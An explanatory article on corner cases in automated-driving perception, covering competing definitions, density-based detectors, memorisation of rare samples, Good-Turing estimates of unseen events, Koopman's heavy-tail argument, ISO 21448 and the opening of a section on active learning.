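# Active learning and data augmentation for rare cases in driving perception

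## What counts as a corner case for a driving perception system?

A driving perception system is the software in an automated vehicle that detects and classifies objects and surfaces from the vehicle's sensor data. Cameras supply colour images, lidar measures distances with laser pulses, and radar measures distance and speed with radio waves. From these inputs, the software works out where the lane runs, which shape is a cyclist and how far away the next car is. Other software then predicts how the cyclist and the car will move and plans the vehicle's path. Engineers build perception systems with machine learning, and these systems fail most often on things that rarely appear in their training data, usually called corner cases. Researchers disagree about what the term covers, and a developer's definition determines which recordings the developer looks for and when a gap in the data counts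 as closed.

### From sensor data to a score

Perception systems perform two main tasks. In object detection, the software draws a box around each object and gives it a class and a confidence value. In semantic segmentation, or pixel labelling, it assigns a class to every pixel of an image. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte, Bär and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that performs semantic segmentation. The network takes in a camera image as a grid of pixels with three colour values each. For every pixel, it computes a score for each of 19 classes, including road, vegetation, sky, person and car, and the class with the highest score becomes the pixel's label. None of the classes is "something else", so the network has to give each pixel of a bear one of the 19 labels, quite possibly with high confidence.

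The network learns from recordings in which people have drawn the boxes or coloured in the pixels by hand. A training program compares the network's output with these labels, measures the error (the loss), and adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce it. Bolte and colleagues ran 210,000 such steps on Cityscapes, a widely used collection of street images from 50 cities. Networks trained this way usually cope with new images that resemble the training images, but the training does not reward correct answers on scenes unlike any in the collection.

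The standard accuracy score for detection is average precision (AP). Each benchmark sets how closely a detected box must match a labelled box of the same class to count as correct. Precision is the share of detected boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector found. Accepting less confident detections raises recall and tends to lower precision. AP averages precision over all levels of recall, so a detector reaches 100% only if it finds every object and gives every correct detection a higher confidence than any false one.

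For pixel labelling the standard is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which rests on the formula

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN).

TP is the number of pixels that the network correctly assigned to a class, FP the number it wrongly assigned to the class, and FN the number it missed. Suppose a pedestrian covers 100 pixels and the network marks 80 of them, plus 20 pixels of road. The IoU is then 80 / (80 + 20 + 20), or about 67%. Benchmarks usually average the IoU over the classes to get the mIoU. Bolte and colleagues' network reached an mIoU of 78.4% on the Cityscapes evaluation images. AP and mIoU are both averages over a test set, so they don't measure how well a network detects bears if the test set contains none. A rare object that does appear, such as an overturned lorry, hardly changes the score of its class when the test set also contains thousands of upright lorries.

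The data a vehicle meets in use also differ from its training data, which is known as distribution shift. For example, Heidecker, Bieshaar and Sick (2024) point out in *Corner cases in machine learning processes* that the public datasets BDD100K, nuScenes and Waymo Open come from the United States, KITTI and A2D2 from Germany, and ApolloScape from China, and that winter scenes are far scarcer than rain or darkness. A second difficulty is the long tail, the many kinds of object and situation that each occur rarely but together are not rare. For instance, if a thousand of these kinds each occur once in ten million kilometres, a fleet meets one of them every ten thousand kilometres on average.

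### Definitions by example

Early definitions of corner cases started from what makes a situation difficult for a driver. Bolte and colleagues defined a corner case as the presence of a "non-predictable relevant object/class in relevant location". All three conditions must hold. An aircraft that suddenly enters the image is hard to predict, but it rarely matters for driving while it is in the sky. A pedestrian behaving erratically matters only if close to the vehicle or its future path.

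Bolte and colleagues also built a detector on this definition. A second network predicts the next video frame from the preceding ones, and the detector computes the prediction error at every pixel. It sets the error to zero everywhere except on eight classes of mobile object (persons, riders, cars and so on). It then weights the remaining errors by height in the image, with full weight in the bottom row and none in the top row, as a rough stand-in for closeness. On a demonstration video from Stuttgart, a woman crossing the street in a bend produced the highest score, which is a sensible result. But lost cargo lying on the lane belongs to none of the eight classes, so this score would miss it unless the first network mistook it for something mobile. They left unknown objects to a separate detector, which had yet to be built.

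*Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021), from the same institute in Braunschweig, offers a broader scheme. It sorts corner cases into five levels, ordered by how hard they are to detect in theory, and describes several situations for each level, much like instructions for people who want to record them.

| Level | What departs from the normal | One of the examples |
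|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Values of a few pixels, or of most of the image | Glare from the sun at the end of a tunnel |
| Domain | The look of the surroundings as a whole | A city after days of heavy snow |
| Object | A kind of object that is new | A bear in a residential street |
| Scene | Known objects in an unusual number or place | A tree lying across a street after a storm |
| Scenario | A course of events over several images | A person stepping out from behind a construction trailer |

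*ExceptionDrive* (2026), a benchmark for the planning software of automated vehicles, still describes corner cases as spanning such levels, from changes in sensor data or appearance up to dangerous interactions. The scheme is useful for planning a recording campaign, since a test team can stage the situations it describes.

Its weakness is that somebody has to decide what is unusual. Breitenstein and colleagues list a major traffic jam at rush hour as a scene-level corner case because known objects appear there in unusual quantity. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) object in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* that the existing Level 3 systems of BMW and Mercedes worked "exclusively" in traffic jams. (At Level 3 the car does all the driving under set conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over on request.) Schmidt also works at BMW, whose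 system supports the objection. It ran at up to 60 km/h on motorways and suited slow traffic and tailbacks, according to BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series*. "Exclusively" goes too far for Mercedes, whose system also came to handle regular German motorway traffic at up to 95 km/h, as Automotive World reported in *Mercedes-Benz upgrades ADAS for the 2026 S-Class*. Both carmakers have since dropped these systems because of cost and limited use, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). The objection still holds, because a traffic jam cannot be abnormal for a system whose main purpose is to drive in one.

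The objection applies more to the listed examples than to the category they illustrate. One could keep the category "known objects in an unusual number" and take "unusual" to mean "unusual in this system's training data". A traffic jam would then not be a corner case for BMW, but it would be for a developer who had recorded only empty roads. Schmidt and colleagues use roughly this reading as their definition.

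### A definition by training data

Their definition takes a sample x, which is what a particular sensor delivers from a real scene, together with its correct label y. The samples and labels that the developers collected for training have a distribution P. The new sample is a corner case if and only if

P(x, y) ≈ 0,

that is, if a sample like this one, with this label, has almost no probability under the training distribution. How dangerous the scene is, or how odd a human driver would find it, plays no part. The sensor does: nightfall changes a camera image a great deal and a lidar measurement very little, so the same street can be a corner case for one and ordinary for the other.

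Schmidt and colleagues then distinguish two variants. A semantic corner case has new content in an otherwise familiar scene. Writing x′ for the part of the image that the new object occupies, the conditions are

P(y) ≈ 0, P(x′) ≈ 0 and P(x) > 0.

The label is missing from the training data and so is anything that looks like the object, while the image as a whole looks familiar. The bear in the residential street fits. A covariate corner case reverses this, with familiar content in an input whose whole appearance has changed:

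P(x) ≈ 0 and P(y) > 0.

Fog is the standard example of a corner case caused by unfamiliar conditions. Cars and pedestrians are in the label set, but no training image looks like the foggy scene. An unknown object can also appear in unfamiliar conditions, such as on a foggy road.

The older levels map imperfectly onto these variants. Pixel and domain levels become covariate cases, and the object level becomes semantic. The scene level is harder to place: Schmidt and colleagues assign it to the semantic variant in their text but mark it under both in their comparison table. They add that a tree in the wrong place behaves like an unknown object only for a network whose recognition of trees depends on their location. For other networks, it is an ordinary tree and not a corner case. Scenarios that never occurred in training can fall under either variant, but much of the scenario level concerns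 behaviour over time, which a definition for single samples does not cover.

The formulas also leave gaps. Schmidt and colleagues intend the semantic variant to include unfamiliar versions of familiar categories, but an unusual lorry still has the label "truck", for which P(y) is well above zero. Whether it qualifies depends on how finely the developers divided their labels. Heidecker and colleagues describe a taxi with a life-size person printed on it, which a detector reported as a real person. Pictures of people and the label "car" are both common in training data, and only their combination is rare, so the taxi satisfies the general definition but neither of its variants.

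P is also hard to measure. Hardly any two camera images are identical pixel for pixel, so taken literally, every new image would have probability zero. Schmidt and colleagues therefore measure closeness in a network's embedding, the list of numbers by which the network represents an image, where similar images lie close together. One of their two methods takes the distance from the new image to its 50th-nearest neighbour among the training images. A larger distance means a lower estimated density. This works, but the result depends on the network that computes the embedding, which the formula was meant to avoid. The "≈" in the formula also leaves the developer to choose a threshold. When Schmidt and colleagues added artificial fog of rising density to Cityscapes images, their detector's score for telling foggy from clear images (50% is guessing, 100% is perfect) rose from 68% in the lightest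 fog to 98.5% in the thickest. Over the same range, the mIoU of one segmentation network fell from 75.8% to 68.5%. They conclude that light fog is barely a corner case.

### The child behind the parked car

Schmidt and colleagues consider a child running out from between parked cars, which a driving instructor might well give as an example of a corner case, to be mostly not a perception problem. Children and parked cars are both common in training data. Just before the child appears, the image shows a parked car, so a system that outputs "car" has made no error. The vehicle needs a rule of conduct, which they phrase as "drive slowly near parked cars, since children can appear". The information this requires has to come from earlier images or prior knowledge, because the present image does not contain it. They call such situations observability corner cases and leave them to future work.

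*Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the same difficulty with a turning car that briefly blocks the view of a crossing pedestrian. A description of the middle image alone would omit the pedestrian, so the paper proposes keeping the pedestrian in the description, marked "visible: false". It classifies the event as a risky scenario, meaning dangerous but known. Breitenstein and colleagues had classified the person behind the construction trailer as an anomalous scenario, meaning dangerous and unknown. The two situations differ slightly, since the person behind the trailer was never in view beforehand, but two teams sorting by example seem unlikely to always agree on the category.

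A crash in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 illustrates the distinction. A driverless Waymo taxi struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school, causing minor injuries. NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation. Waymo, quoted in The Independent's *Waymo hits child near California elementary school*, said that its system detected the child as soon as the child began to emerge, and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. If the company's account is right, more labelled images of children would have changed little, and the open question is whether 17 mph was a sensible speed past double-parked cars at drop-off time.

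### A corner case for whom?

Heidecker and colleagues start from the model and its task. In their description, a corner case is a sample that is relevant to the task, on which the model is highly uncertain, and of which more examples in training would be expected to improve the model. Their formula puts a threshold τ on a weighted loss:

min over ŷ of ∫ w(x, y, c) · l(y, ŷ) · p(y | x) dy > τ.

Here ŷ is a possible prediction, l(y, ŷ) is the loss if the truth is y, and p(y | x) is the probability of each truth given the input. The weight w is how much the sample matters in the context c, so a cyclist a few metres ahead can count for far more than one in the distance. (The published formula has "arg min", which would yield a prediction, but the accompanying text shows that the loss itself is meant.) A sample is a corner case if even the best available prediction has a high expected loss.

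The two accounts classify some simple examples differently. Cityscapes contains no aircraft, so for Schmidt and colleagues a plane in an image is a semantic corner case. Heidecker and colleagues could give a plane high in the sky a weight near zero and so ignore it, much as Bolte and colleagues did. If the training data contain many images of pedestrians in green shirts in front of green hedges, and the network's predictions on such images are still uncertain, then such an image is a corner case for Heidecker and colleagues but an ordinary sample for Schmidt and colleagues.

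Schmidt and colleagues object to relevance weights because there is no settled way to choose them, and to definitions tied to one model because the same image can then be a corner case for one network and not for another. Both objections are fair. The p(y | x) term causes a further problem. If it holds the true probabilities, the minimum loss reflects only aleatoric uncertainty, the ambiguity in the input itself, which no amount of data removes. Epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of training data, enters only if the model's own estimate of p(y | x) is used instead, as in Heidecker and colleagues' worked example. The formula can therefore flag samples for which more labelling would not help, although their verbal description excludes such samples. The data-based definition is better suited to filling gaps in a dataset. However, a developer cannot use it to decide which gaps are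 worth the money, and that decision seems to require some version of w.

### Two ways to fill the gaps

Since the 2025 definition depends on what the training data contain, the obvious response to a corner case is to change those data, and Schmidt and colleagues name two ways of doing so. One is active learning, which helps developers choose what to label when a fleet records far more than they can afford to label. They train a model on the labelled data, use an acquisition function to score and rank the unlabelled samples, have people label the top-ranked ones, and train again, for as many rounds as the budget allows. Bogdoll and colleagues mention an early application to weather-related corner cases. Active learning can address both variants of corner case, because the newly labelled samples may show a strange object or a familiar one in sleet. However, it can only select from what the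 vehicles have recorded, so it can't supply examples of an object, such as a bear, that no camera has captured.

The other is augmentation, which adds altered copies of training samples and keeps the original labels. Mild forms are routine. Bolte and colleagues, for example, randomly resized, cropped and mirrored their images during training. To prepare for corner cases, developers imitate the disturbances they expect, for instance by drawing artificial fog over a clear street or blanking out pixels as a broken sensor would. Fog doesn't change which objects are in the scene, so the images don't need new labels. In terms of the definition, the foggy copies raise P(x) where it was near zero and leave the set of labels unchanged. Augmentation therefore suits covariate corner cases, provided that the artificial fog resembles real fog, but it doesn't help with an object whose label the dataset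 lacks.

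## Does labelling a rare sample stop it being a corner case?

Under the data-based definition, a rare sample stops being a corner case once developers add it to the training data, as Schmidt and colleagues point out. They apply the same reasoning to whole conditions, so fog is no longer a corner case for a system trained on fog. They conclude that active learning and augmentation can resolve corner cases.

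"Resolve" could mean that the training data now cover the sample, that the model now handles other samples like it, or that the vehicle is now safe around such things. Only the first follows from the definition, because the condition P(x, y) ≈ 0 concerns the dataset and includes neither the model's output nor the vehicle's speed. A developer who labels an image of an overturned lorry and adds it to the training data changes P, but the model stays the same until it is retrained. Schmidt and colleagues even count the validation and test images as part of the collected data, although the network never learns from them. Even a vehicle whose model recognises every child can be unsafe if it drives too fast past parked cars.

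Under the definition, the added sample is covered, but no vehicle will ever encounter that exact image again, so it matters how far the coverage extends to similar images. Schmidt and colleagues' detector can be used to determine this.

### One foggy image, then fifty

The detector starts from a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes, whose 2,975 training images contain no bad weather. The network's encoder turns each image into a coarse grid of feature values. The detector averages each feature over the grid, which leaves one vector per image, and stores the vectors of all the training images. A new image with vector Z′ gets its score from the 50th-nearest of these, Z₍₅₀₎:

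s = −‖Z′ − Z₍₅₀₎‖².

If the score falls below a threshold, the detector reports a corner case.

As an invented example, suppose that the 50 clear images nearest to a typical foggy image lie between 10 and 10.5 units away, and that foggy images from the same morning lie within 2 units of each other. The foggy image then scores −10.5², or about −110. After the developer labels one foggy image and adds it, the next foggy image has a neighbour only 2 units away. But its 50th-nearest neighbour is the clear image that used to be 49th, at perhaps 10.49 units, so it still scores about −110. The added image scores no better, because its 50th neighbour is also a clear image, even though it lies at distance zero from itself. The detector therefore still reports a corner case where, by the definition, there no longer is one.

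When the set contains 49 foggy images, the 50th-nearest neighbour of the next foggy image is the nearest clear image, and the score is −100. Once a 50th foggy image is added to the set, the 50th-nearest neighbour is within 2 units, and the score rises to at least −4.

The jump comes at 50 because Schmidt and colleagues chose the 50th neighbour. If they had chosen the first, a single image would have been enough. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) uses the same kind of score for image classifiers and sets the threshold from familiar images alone. A developer therefore needs no fog images to calibrate it, but still has to choose the number of neighbours. Schmidt and colleagues' other detector fits a smooth density, a mixture of Gaussian bell curves, to the stored vectors. It has no such jump, but one image among 2,976 hardly changes the fit either.

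Fifty foggy images may also lack variety. Fifty copies of one picture, or fifty consecutive video frames covering about two seconds of driving, would raise the score as much as pictures from fifty different mornings. The example also keeps the encoder fixed, but retraining would change the encoder and all the distances.

### What the detectors measure

Schmidt and colleagues tested both detectors on distinguishing Cityscapes images from those in five other datasets. The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a detector rates a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one. For comparison, they averaged the pixel-by-pixel uncertainty of two segmentation networks built to flag unknown objects, U3HS and P2F.

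| Compared with Cityscapes | Gaussian mixture | 50th neighbour | U3HS uncertainty | P2F uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian roads (IDD) | 99.78 | 99.76 | 9.51 | 70.16 |
| German roads (A2D2) | 99.86 | 99.85 | 37.02 | 18.50 |
| Real fog, rain, snow and night (ACDC) | 99.89 | 99.90 | 29.52 | 44.87 |
| Artificial rain | 99.07 | 98.92 | 44.58 | 49.65 |
| Artificial fog | 84.50 | 85.12 | 50.22 | 66.01 |

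The density detectors are nearly perfect on the first three datasets, but this may be partly because the datasets come from different cameras and the detectors pick up differences between cameras. Schmidt and colleagues included A2D2 as a minor shift and the Indian roads as a major one, yet the detectors separate both equally well. Scores are lower on the artificial weather, which is drawn onto Cityscapes images, so the detectors can't rely on a change of camera.

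In the uncertainty columns, U3HS has an AUROC of 9.51, far worse than guessing, which means that it was on average less uncertain on Indian roads than on the streets it had trained on. Schmidt and colleagues blame poorly calibrated networks and the averaging, which hides where in the image the uncertainty lies. Whatever the cause, a network's average confidence is a poor guide to whether its training data cover the scene.

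The fog experiment mentioned earlier covered both networks, and U3HS lost accuracy as well.

| Fog density | Detection AUROC | mIoU of P2F | mIoU of U3HS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 67.81 | 75.79 | 58.81 |
| 0.01 | 87.21 | 73.64 | 56.18 |
| 0.02 | 98.50 | 68.49 | 51.89 |

Schmidt and colleagues report absolute correlations above 0.9 between detection and accuracy, but three fog levels are weak evidence for a correlation. Detection and accuracy also change at very different rates. In the thickest fog, almost every image counts as a corner case, yet P2F's accuracy is only about a tenth lower than in the lightest fog.

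Simulated sensor faults gave similar results. Larger patches of white pixels and stronger noise were easier to detect, with near-perfect rank correlations. The test used no patches smaller than 0.7% of the image because the detector did not find them reliably. On a full-size Cityscapes image, a square patch of that size is about 120 pixels wide, big enough to hide a distant pedestrian.

Schmidt and colleagues also combined two shifts by adding fog to Lost and Found, a dataset of small obstacles such as lost cargo on the road. They measured how well U3HS and P2F picked out the obstacle pixels. U3HS fell from an AP of 55.8% without fog to 50.1% in the thickest fog. At a threshold that catches 95% of the obstacle pixels, the share of ordinary pixels it wrongly flagged rose from 26.1% to 40.8%. P2F's AP rose from 66.6% to 69.6%, with false alarms nearly unchanged. Both networks were tested on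 the same images, so the distance from ordinary Cityscapes scenes was the same for both, but the fog hurt only U3HS. The data-based definition deliberately leaves out the model, so it cannot account for this difference.

This suggests treating "corner case" as a matter of degree that depends on how many training images are near a sample. Classifying a sample as a corner case or not requires a threshold. Labelling one rare sample makes its neighbours slightly less rare, but a separate test is needed to show whether the model has improved.

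### Retraining on a handful of rare samples

Suppose the developer does retrain, with the one foggy image in the set. In each pass over the data, the network sees 2,976 images, of which only one, or about 0.03%, shows fog. The usual remedy is oversampling. *LTDA-Drive* (2025), which presents a method for generating rare road objects, describes two common forms: showing images with rare objects more often, and pasting rare objects into ordinary scenes. Showing the foggy image 50 times per pass would raise its share to 1.7%, but every copy would show the same street in the same fog.

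Pasting objects into scenes adds some variety. *Scene-Aware Location Modeling for Data Augmentation in Automotive Object Detection* (2025) tested a method that inserts generated objects into street scenes from the nuImages dataset. The gains were largest for scarce classes such as trailers (0.6% of the labelled objects) and construction vehicles (0.9%), probably because the method can oversample them. According to the paper, variety among the inserted objects may matter more than realistic placement for the rarest classes in another dataset, BDD100K.

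Loss weighting multiplies the penalty for mistakes on rare images without changing the images themselves. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) tried weight ratios up to 256 to 1 and found a strong effect early in training that faded until, for most ratios, the weighted and unweighted networks were indistinguishable. This is plausibly because a large network eventually fits nearly all its training samples, and multiplying an error close to zero changes little. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the effect. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated such experiments, including a test on unbalanced classes, and reached consistent conclusions. Both papers tested mainly classifiers, and a detector whose training stops earlier may keep more of the benefit.

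If a network fits the rare sample, it may have learned something general or merely memorised that image. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, measures memorisation of a sample i as

mem(i) = Pr[correct on i after training with i] − Pr[correct on i after training without i],

with the probabilities taken over the randomness of training. A value near 1 means that the network gets the image right only because it trained on it. Engineers usually regard this as a fault, but Feldman argues that in a long-tailed world it is necessary.

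The argument treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Lorries, for instance, include common upright ones on motorways and rare overturned ones. In a dataset of n samples, a subpopulation with a frequency of about 1/n tends to appear about once. Memorising that sample improves accuracy, because more of its kind will appear in use. A far rarer subpopulation may also happen to leave one sample, and memorising it gains almost nothing. A learner can't tell from a single sample which case it is, so it has to memorise both to get close to the best possible accuracy. Feldman gives an example with 50,000 samples and 50,000 subpopulations, whose frequencies are proportional to 1/rank (a Zipf distribution). About 17% of the samples are then the only ones from their subpopulation, and a learner that does not fit them falls about 7 percentage points short of the best achievable accuracy.

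Memorising one labelled lorry helps a network with other lorries in the same subpopulation only if its answers across that subpopulation are correlated. Feldman calls this coupling, shows that it holds for some simple methods, and considers it likely for deep networks.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, trained 2,000 networks on random 70% portions of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and compared the networks that had seen a given image with those that hadn't. About 32% of the training images had a memorisation value of at least 0.3, meaning that training on the image raised the chance of classifying it correctly by at least 30 percentage points. Removing all of these images lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a random set of the same size. Of the 50,000 test images, 1,298 depended strongly on exactly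 one training image, and the two usually looked alike. So a single labelled sample can help a network classify other images, but mostly ones that look very similar.

Under this theory, a model memorises a wrong label on a one-off sample as readily as a correct one, because no similar samples contradict it. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that memorisation can do harm when many labels are wrong, and says it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to typical datasets. A second annotator is therefore more useful for rare samples than for common ones.

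Feldman and Zhang retrained only the last layer of their networks to save computing time, but this method failed completely to detect memorised images, which indicates that memorisation happens deeper in the network. A developer who freezes everything but the last layer may therefore get little from one rare image. Training the whole network further on the new samples alone risks forgetting, where the network gets worse at common cases as it adapts to rare ones. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) found severe forgetting when developers fine-tuned all the parameters of vision-language models on driving data. LoRA, a lighter method that trains only a small set of added parameters, caused less forgetting, but most models then did worse on the long-tail test cases. *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) used a more targeted method to refine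 a planning model on its hard cases, which reduced forgetting by 41% compared with full tuning by reinforcement learning. Neither paper is about a plain object detector. For detectors, it is probably safer to train on the old and new data together, even though a full run takes more computing time.

### How much of the tail is left?

Now suppose that the developer labels every unusual event the fleet has ever logged, and that the model learns all of them. How often will the next event be of a kind that nobody has seen? A method that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, gives an answer from the log alone:

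share of future events of unseen kinds ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (number of events).

With 10,000 logged events and 400 kinds that appear once, the answer is 400 / 10,000, or 4%.

If the 10,000 logged events are shuffled, the last one has a 4% chance of being one of the 400 one-offs, the events whose kind appears nowhere else in the log. Event 10,001 has almost the same chance of being of a kind that the log doesn't contain.

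To make this exact, let kind x have probability pₓ. After n independent events, kind x is still unseen with probability (1 − pₓ)ⁿ, so the unseen kinds have a total probability, called the missing mass M₀, with the expected value

E[M₀] = Σ pₓ (1 − pₓ)ⁿ.

Kind x appears exactly once with probability n pₓ (1 − pₓ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected number of one-offs, Φ₁, and dividing by n gives

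E[Φ₁] / n = Σ pₓ (1 − pₓ)ⁿ⁻¹.

The two sums differ only by a factor of (1 − pₓ) in each term, which is close to 1 for any rare kind. The total difference is at most 1/n, or 0.01 percentage points for 10,000 events. Chance affects the estimate more. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) bounds the worst-case mean squared error of the estimate at 0.618/n, so the typical error for the same number of events is at most about 0.8 percentage points.

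The method also applies to kinds that developers have seen, but not often. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) studies the total probability of all kinds seen exactly k times. Good and Turing's estimate is (k + 1)Φₖ₊₁ / n, where Φₖ₊₁ is the number of kinds seen k + 1 times. If 150 kinds in the log appear twice, then kinds seen exactly once make up about 2 × 150 / 10,000, or 3%, of future events. Adding the 4% from unseen kinds gives about 7% of events for which the developer has at most one example. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) proposes this sort of total, with a threshold that the developer sets, as a measure of deployment risk. This fits the idea that coverage is a matter of degree, since a developer who wants 50 examples of each kind would find a much larger gap than 4%.

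*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to failures of AI agents and sets out the assumptions. Events must be drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the one the system will meet in use. Driving logs easily violate these assumptions, because one snowstorm produces hundreds of related events and a launch in a new city changes the distribution. The log must also be complete, but it won't contain an object that the perception system missed without anyone noticing.

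The estimate also needs a rule for when two events are of the same kind, and a developer can change the estimate a lot by changing that rule. If every image is its own kind, every event is a one-off and the estimate is 100%. If "animal on the road" is a single kind, the first bear doesn't count as new once other animals have been seen. Li and colleagues allow flexible rules, such as similarity in an embedding, or whether existing fixes would already have dealt with the failure. The second rule seems the most useful for a fleet.

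A developer who recalculates the figure every week and stops testing once it falls below a target will tend to stop in a week when it is low by luck. Li and colleagues therefore construct an upper bound that holds at all times simultaneously, with a chosen confidence. In their tests on logs of coding agents, it was tighter than even a simple Good-Turing bound valid only for a single check.

*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) calculates how many recorded scenarios a dataset needs before it contains, with a given confidence, every category above a given frequency. For example, a single category with a frequency of 0.03% has a 95% probability of appearing at least once in 10,000 independent events. This calculation is useful for ruling out large gaps, but it does not show how common the rarer categories are in total.

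### Koopman's heavy tail

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on automated vehicle safety for about 30 years, builds an argument around that sum. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), he compares two imaginary worlds. In both, a vehicle meets a dangerous surprise once per million miles, and the developer tests for a billion miles and fixes everything that comes up.

In one world there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. A billion miles of testing turns up each kind about ten times, and with luck the developer fixes them all. In the other world there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. The same amount of testing turns up only about 1% of them, and after the developer fixes those, the vehicle still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles on average, compared with every 1 million before.

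A developer with a good log can use Good and Turing's estimate to tell which of these worlds the fleet is in. Both test logs contain about 1,000 surprises. In the world with 100 kinds, almost no surprise is the only one of its kind in the log, and the estimated missing mass is close to zero. In the world with 100,000 kinds, about 990 are, and the estimate is 99%. Koopman's numbers are hypothetical, and the slide that applies them to real roads has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution".

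*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that a cycle of driving, failing and fixing may never reach acceptable safety, and that vehicles need to detect when they face a surprise. Retesting on the repaired cases doesn't help much. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) cite the "pesticide paradox" from software testing, in which a system debugged until it passes its tests is free only of the bugs those tests can find.

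More recently, Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* defines edge cases much as Schmidt and colleagues define corner cases, as things missing from or under-represented in the training data. Koopman adds that many of them are new combinations of ordinary things. A person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign is a pedestrian at a junction, but if the person is holding a stop sign on a loose pole, they are a construction worker and the car must wait until the sign turns. Just 1,000 familiar kinds of thing form almost 500,000 pairs. Koopman also warns that retraining on a known case may fail, citing Waymo's trouble around school buses, and expects robotaxis to depend on remote human assistants for a long time.

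Models can generalise across kinds, so an unseen kind need not cause a failure. A car can brake for a bear without classifying it as a bear. Schmidt and colleagues show example images in which U3HS and P2F mark a bear as an unknown object, although bears were not among their training classes. If 4% of events involve unseen kinds and a perception system handles nine out of ten of those kinds, about 0.4% of events go wrong.

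There is also some evidence that models can handle rare features in combinations they have not seen. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, prove that a linear model can do this even if it saw each feature only once. They then trained networks to add up three handwritten digits, with 9 as the rarest digit. Networks that processed each digit separately and then combined the results did well on unseen combinations, but a network that took in all three images at once did much worse. The ability therefore depended on the architecture, and the task was easy to solve by composition because the digits determine the sum. Koopman's stop sign is harder because a model may recognise the person, the pole and the sign perfectly and still fail to detect whether the sign is fixed to the ground.

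I found no study in this literature that measures how many unseen kinds of cases a modern perception system handles correctly on the road, and resolving the dispute largely depends on that number.

### Known and unknown hazards

The car industry's safety standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), separates finding a hazard from removing it. It covers hazards that arise when no component is faulty, for example because a system fails to perceive its surroundings correctly. The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas, by whether they are known or unknown and hazardous or not (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, 2024). Area 2 holds the known hazardous scenarios and area 3 the unknown hazardous ones.

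In these terms, a developer who logs and labels a dangerous event moves it from area 3 to area 2. The event is still hazardous, and it leaves area 2 only after the developer has changed the system, by retraining or perhaps by lowering the speed, and has shown that the vehicle now behaves safely. Reichenbächer and colleagues also stress that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, which depends on how often each occurs and how much harm it does. Labelling a thousand rare events may therefore reduce the risk less than fixing one common and deadly situation.

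The standard requires developers to evaluate known scenarios explicitly and to show by statistical testing that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) reports that the standard lists 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but no way to determine how many hazardous scenarios exist or how probable they are. A Good-Turing estimate restricted to dangerous events, such as Li and colleagues', could supply part of this information, subject to the same assumptions about the log.

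*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) criticises the standard for presuming that developers can write complete enough specifications before deployment. A heavy tail would make that assumption doubtful. The standard's 2022 edition does add a clause that requires manufacturers to define a post-release monitoring process before they release the system, and to reconsider the risk when a hazard that nobody had identified appears in the fleet.

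## How does active learning choose what to label?

In active learning, an acquisition function scores the unlabelled data, and those scores largely determine whether an annotator ever sees a rare object. The scores depend on the current model, which changes with every round of labelling.

### The loop

Sharma, Bersamin and Subramanian (2026), in *Portable Active Learning for Object Detection*, ran a typical loop on the 70,000 training images of BDD100K:

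1. Label 2.5% of the images (1,750), chosen at random, and train a detector on them.
2. Run the detector on all the other images and give each one a score.
3. Send the 1,750 images with the highest scores to annotators.
4. Add the new labels to the training set, retrain the detector and return to step 2.

After four rounds, the training set held 12.5% of the images. (In experiments like this the dataset already has labels, and the "annotators" merely reveal them.)

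Older methods selected one example at a time for labeling. Sener and Savarese (2017) argue in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* that deep networks need batches because a single new image has no measurable effect on accuracy, and a full training run for every image would take far too long.

Starting with randomly chosen images can be a problem for rare classes. If the first 1,750 images contain few buses, the first detector recognizes buses poorly, and its scores for images that contain them are unreliable. In the experiment by Sharma and colleagues, 675 of the first detector's 866 bus detections were false.

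### Stored pool or sensor stream

This loop is pool-based. The algorithm compares all the recordings in a data centre before selecting any, and images it passes over can be selected in a later round. In stream-based active learning, the vehicle scores each frame as it arrives and must keep or drop it immediately. This avoids uploading and storing the dropped frames, but they can't be recovered if a later model would have selected them. The vehicle also can't compare a frame with those still to come, so it uses a threshold instead of a ranking. If the threshold is too low, the vehicle uses up its budget early in the drive.

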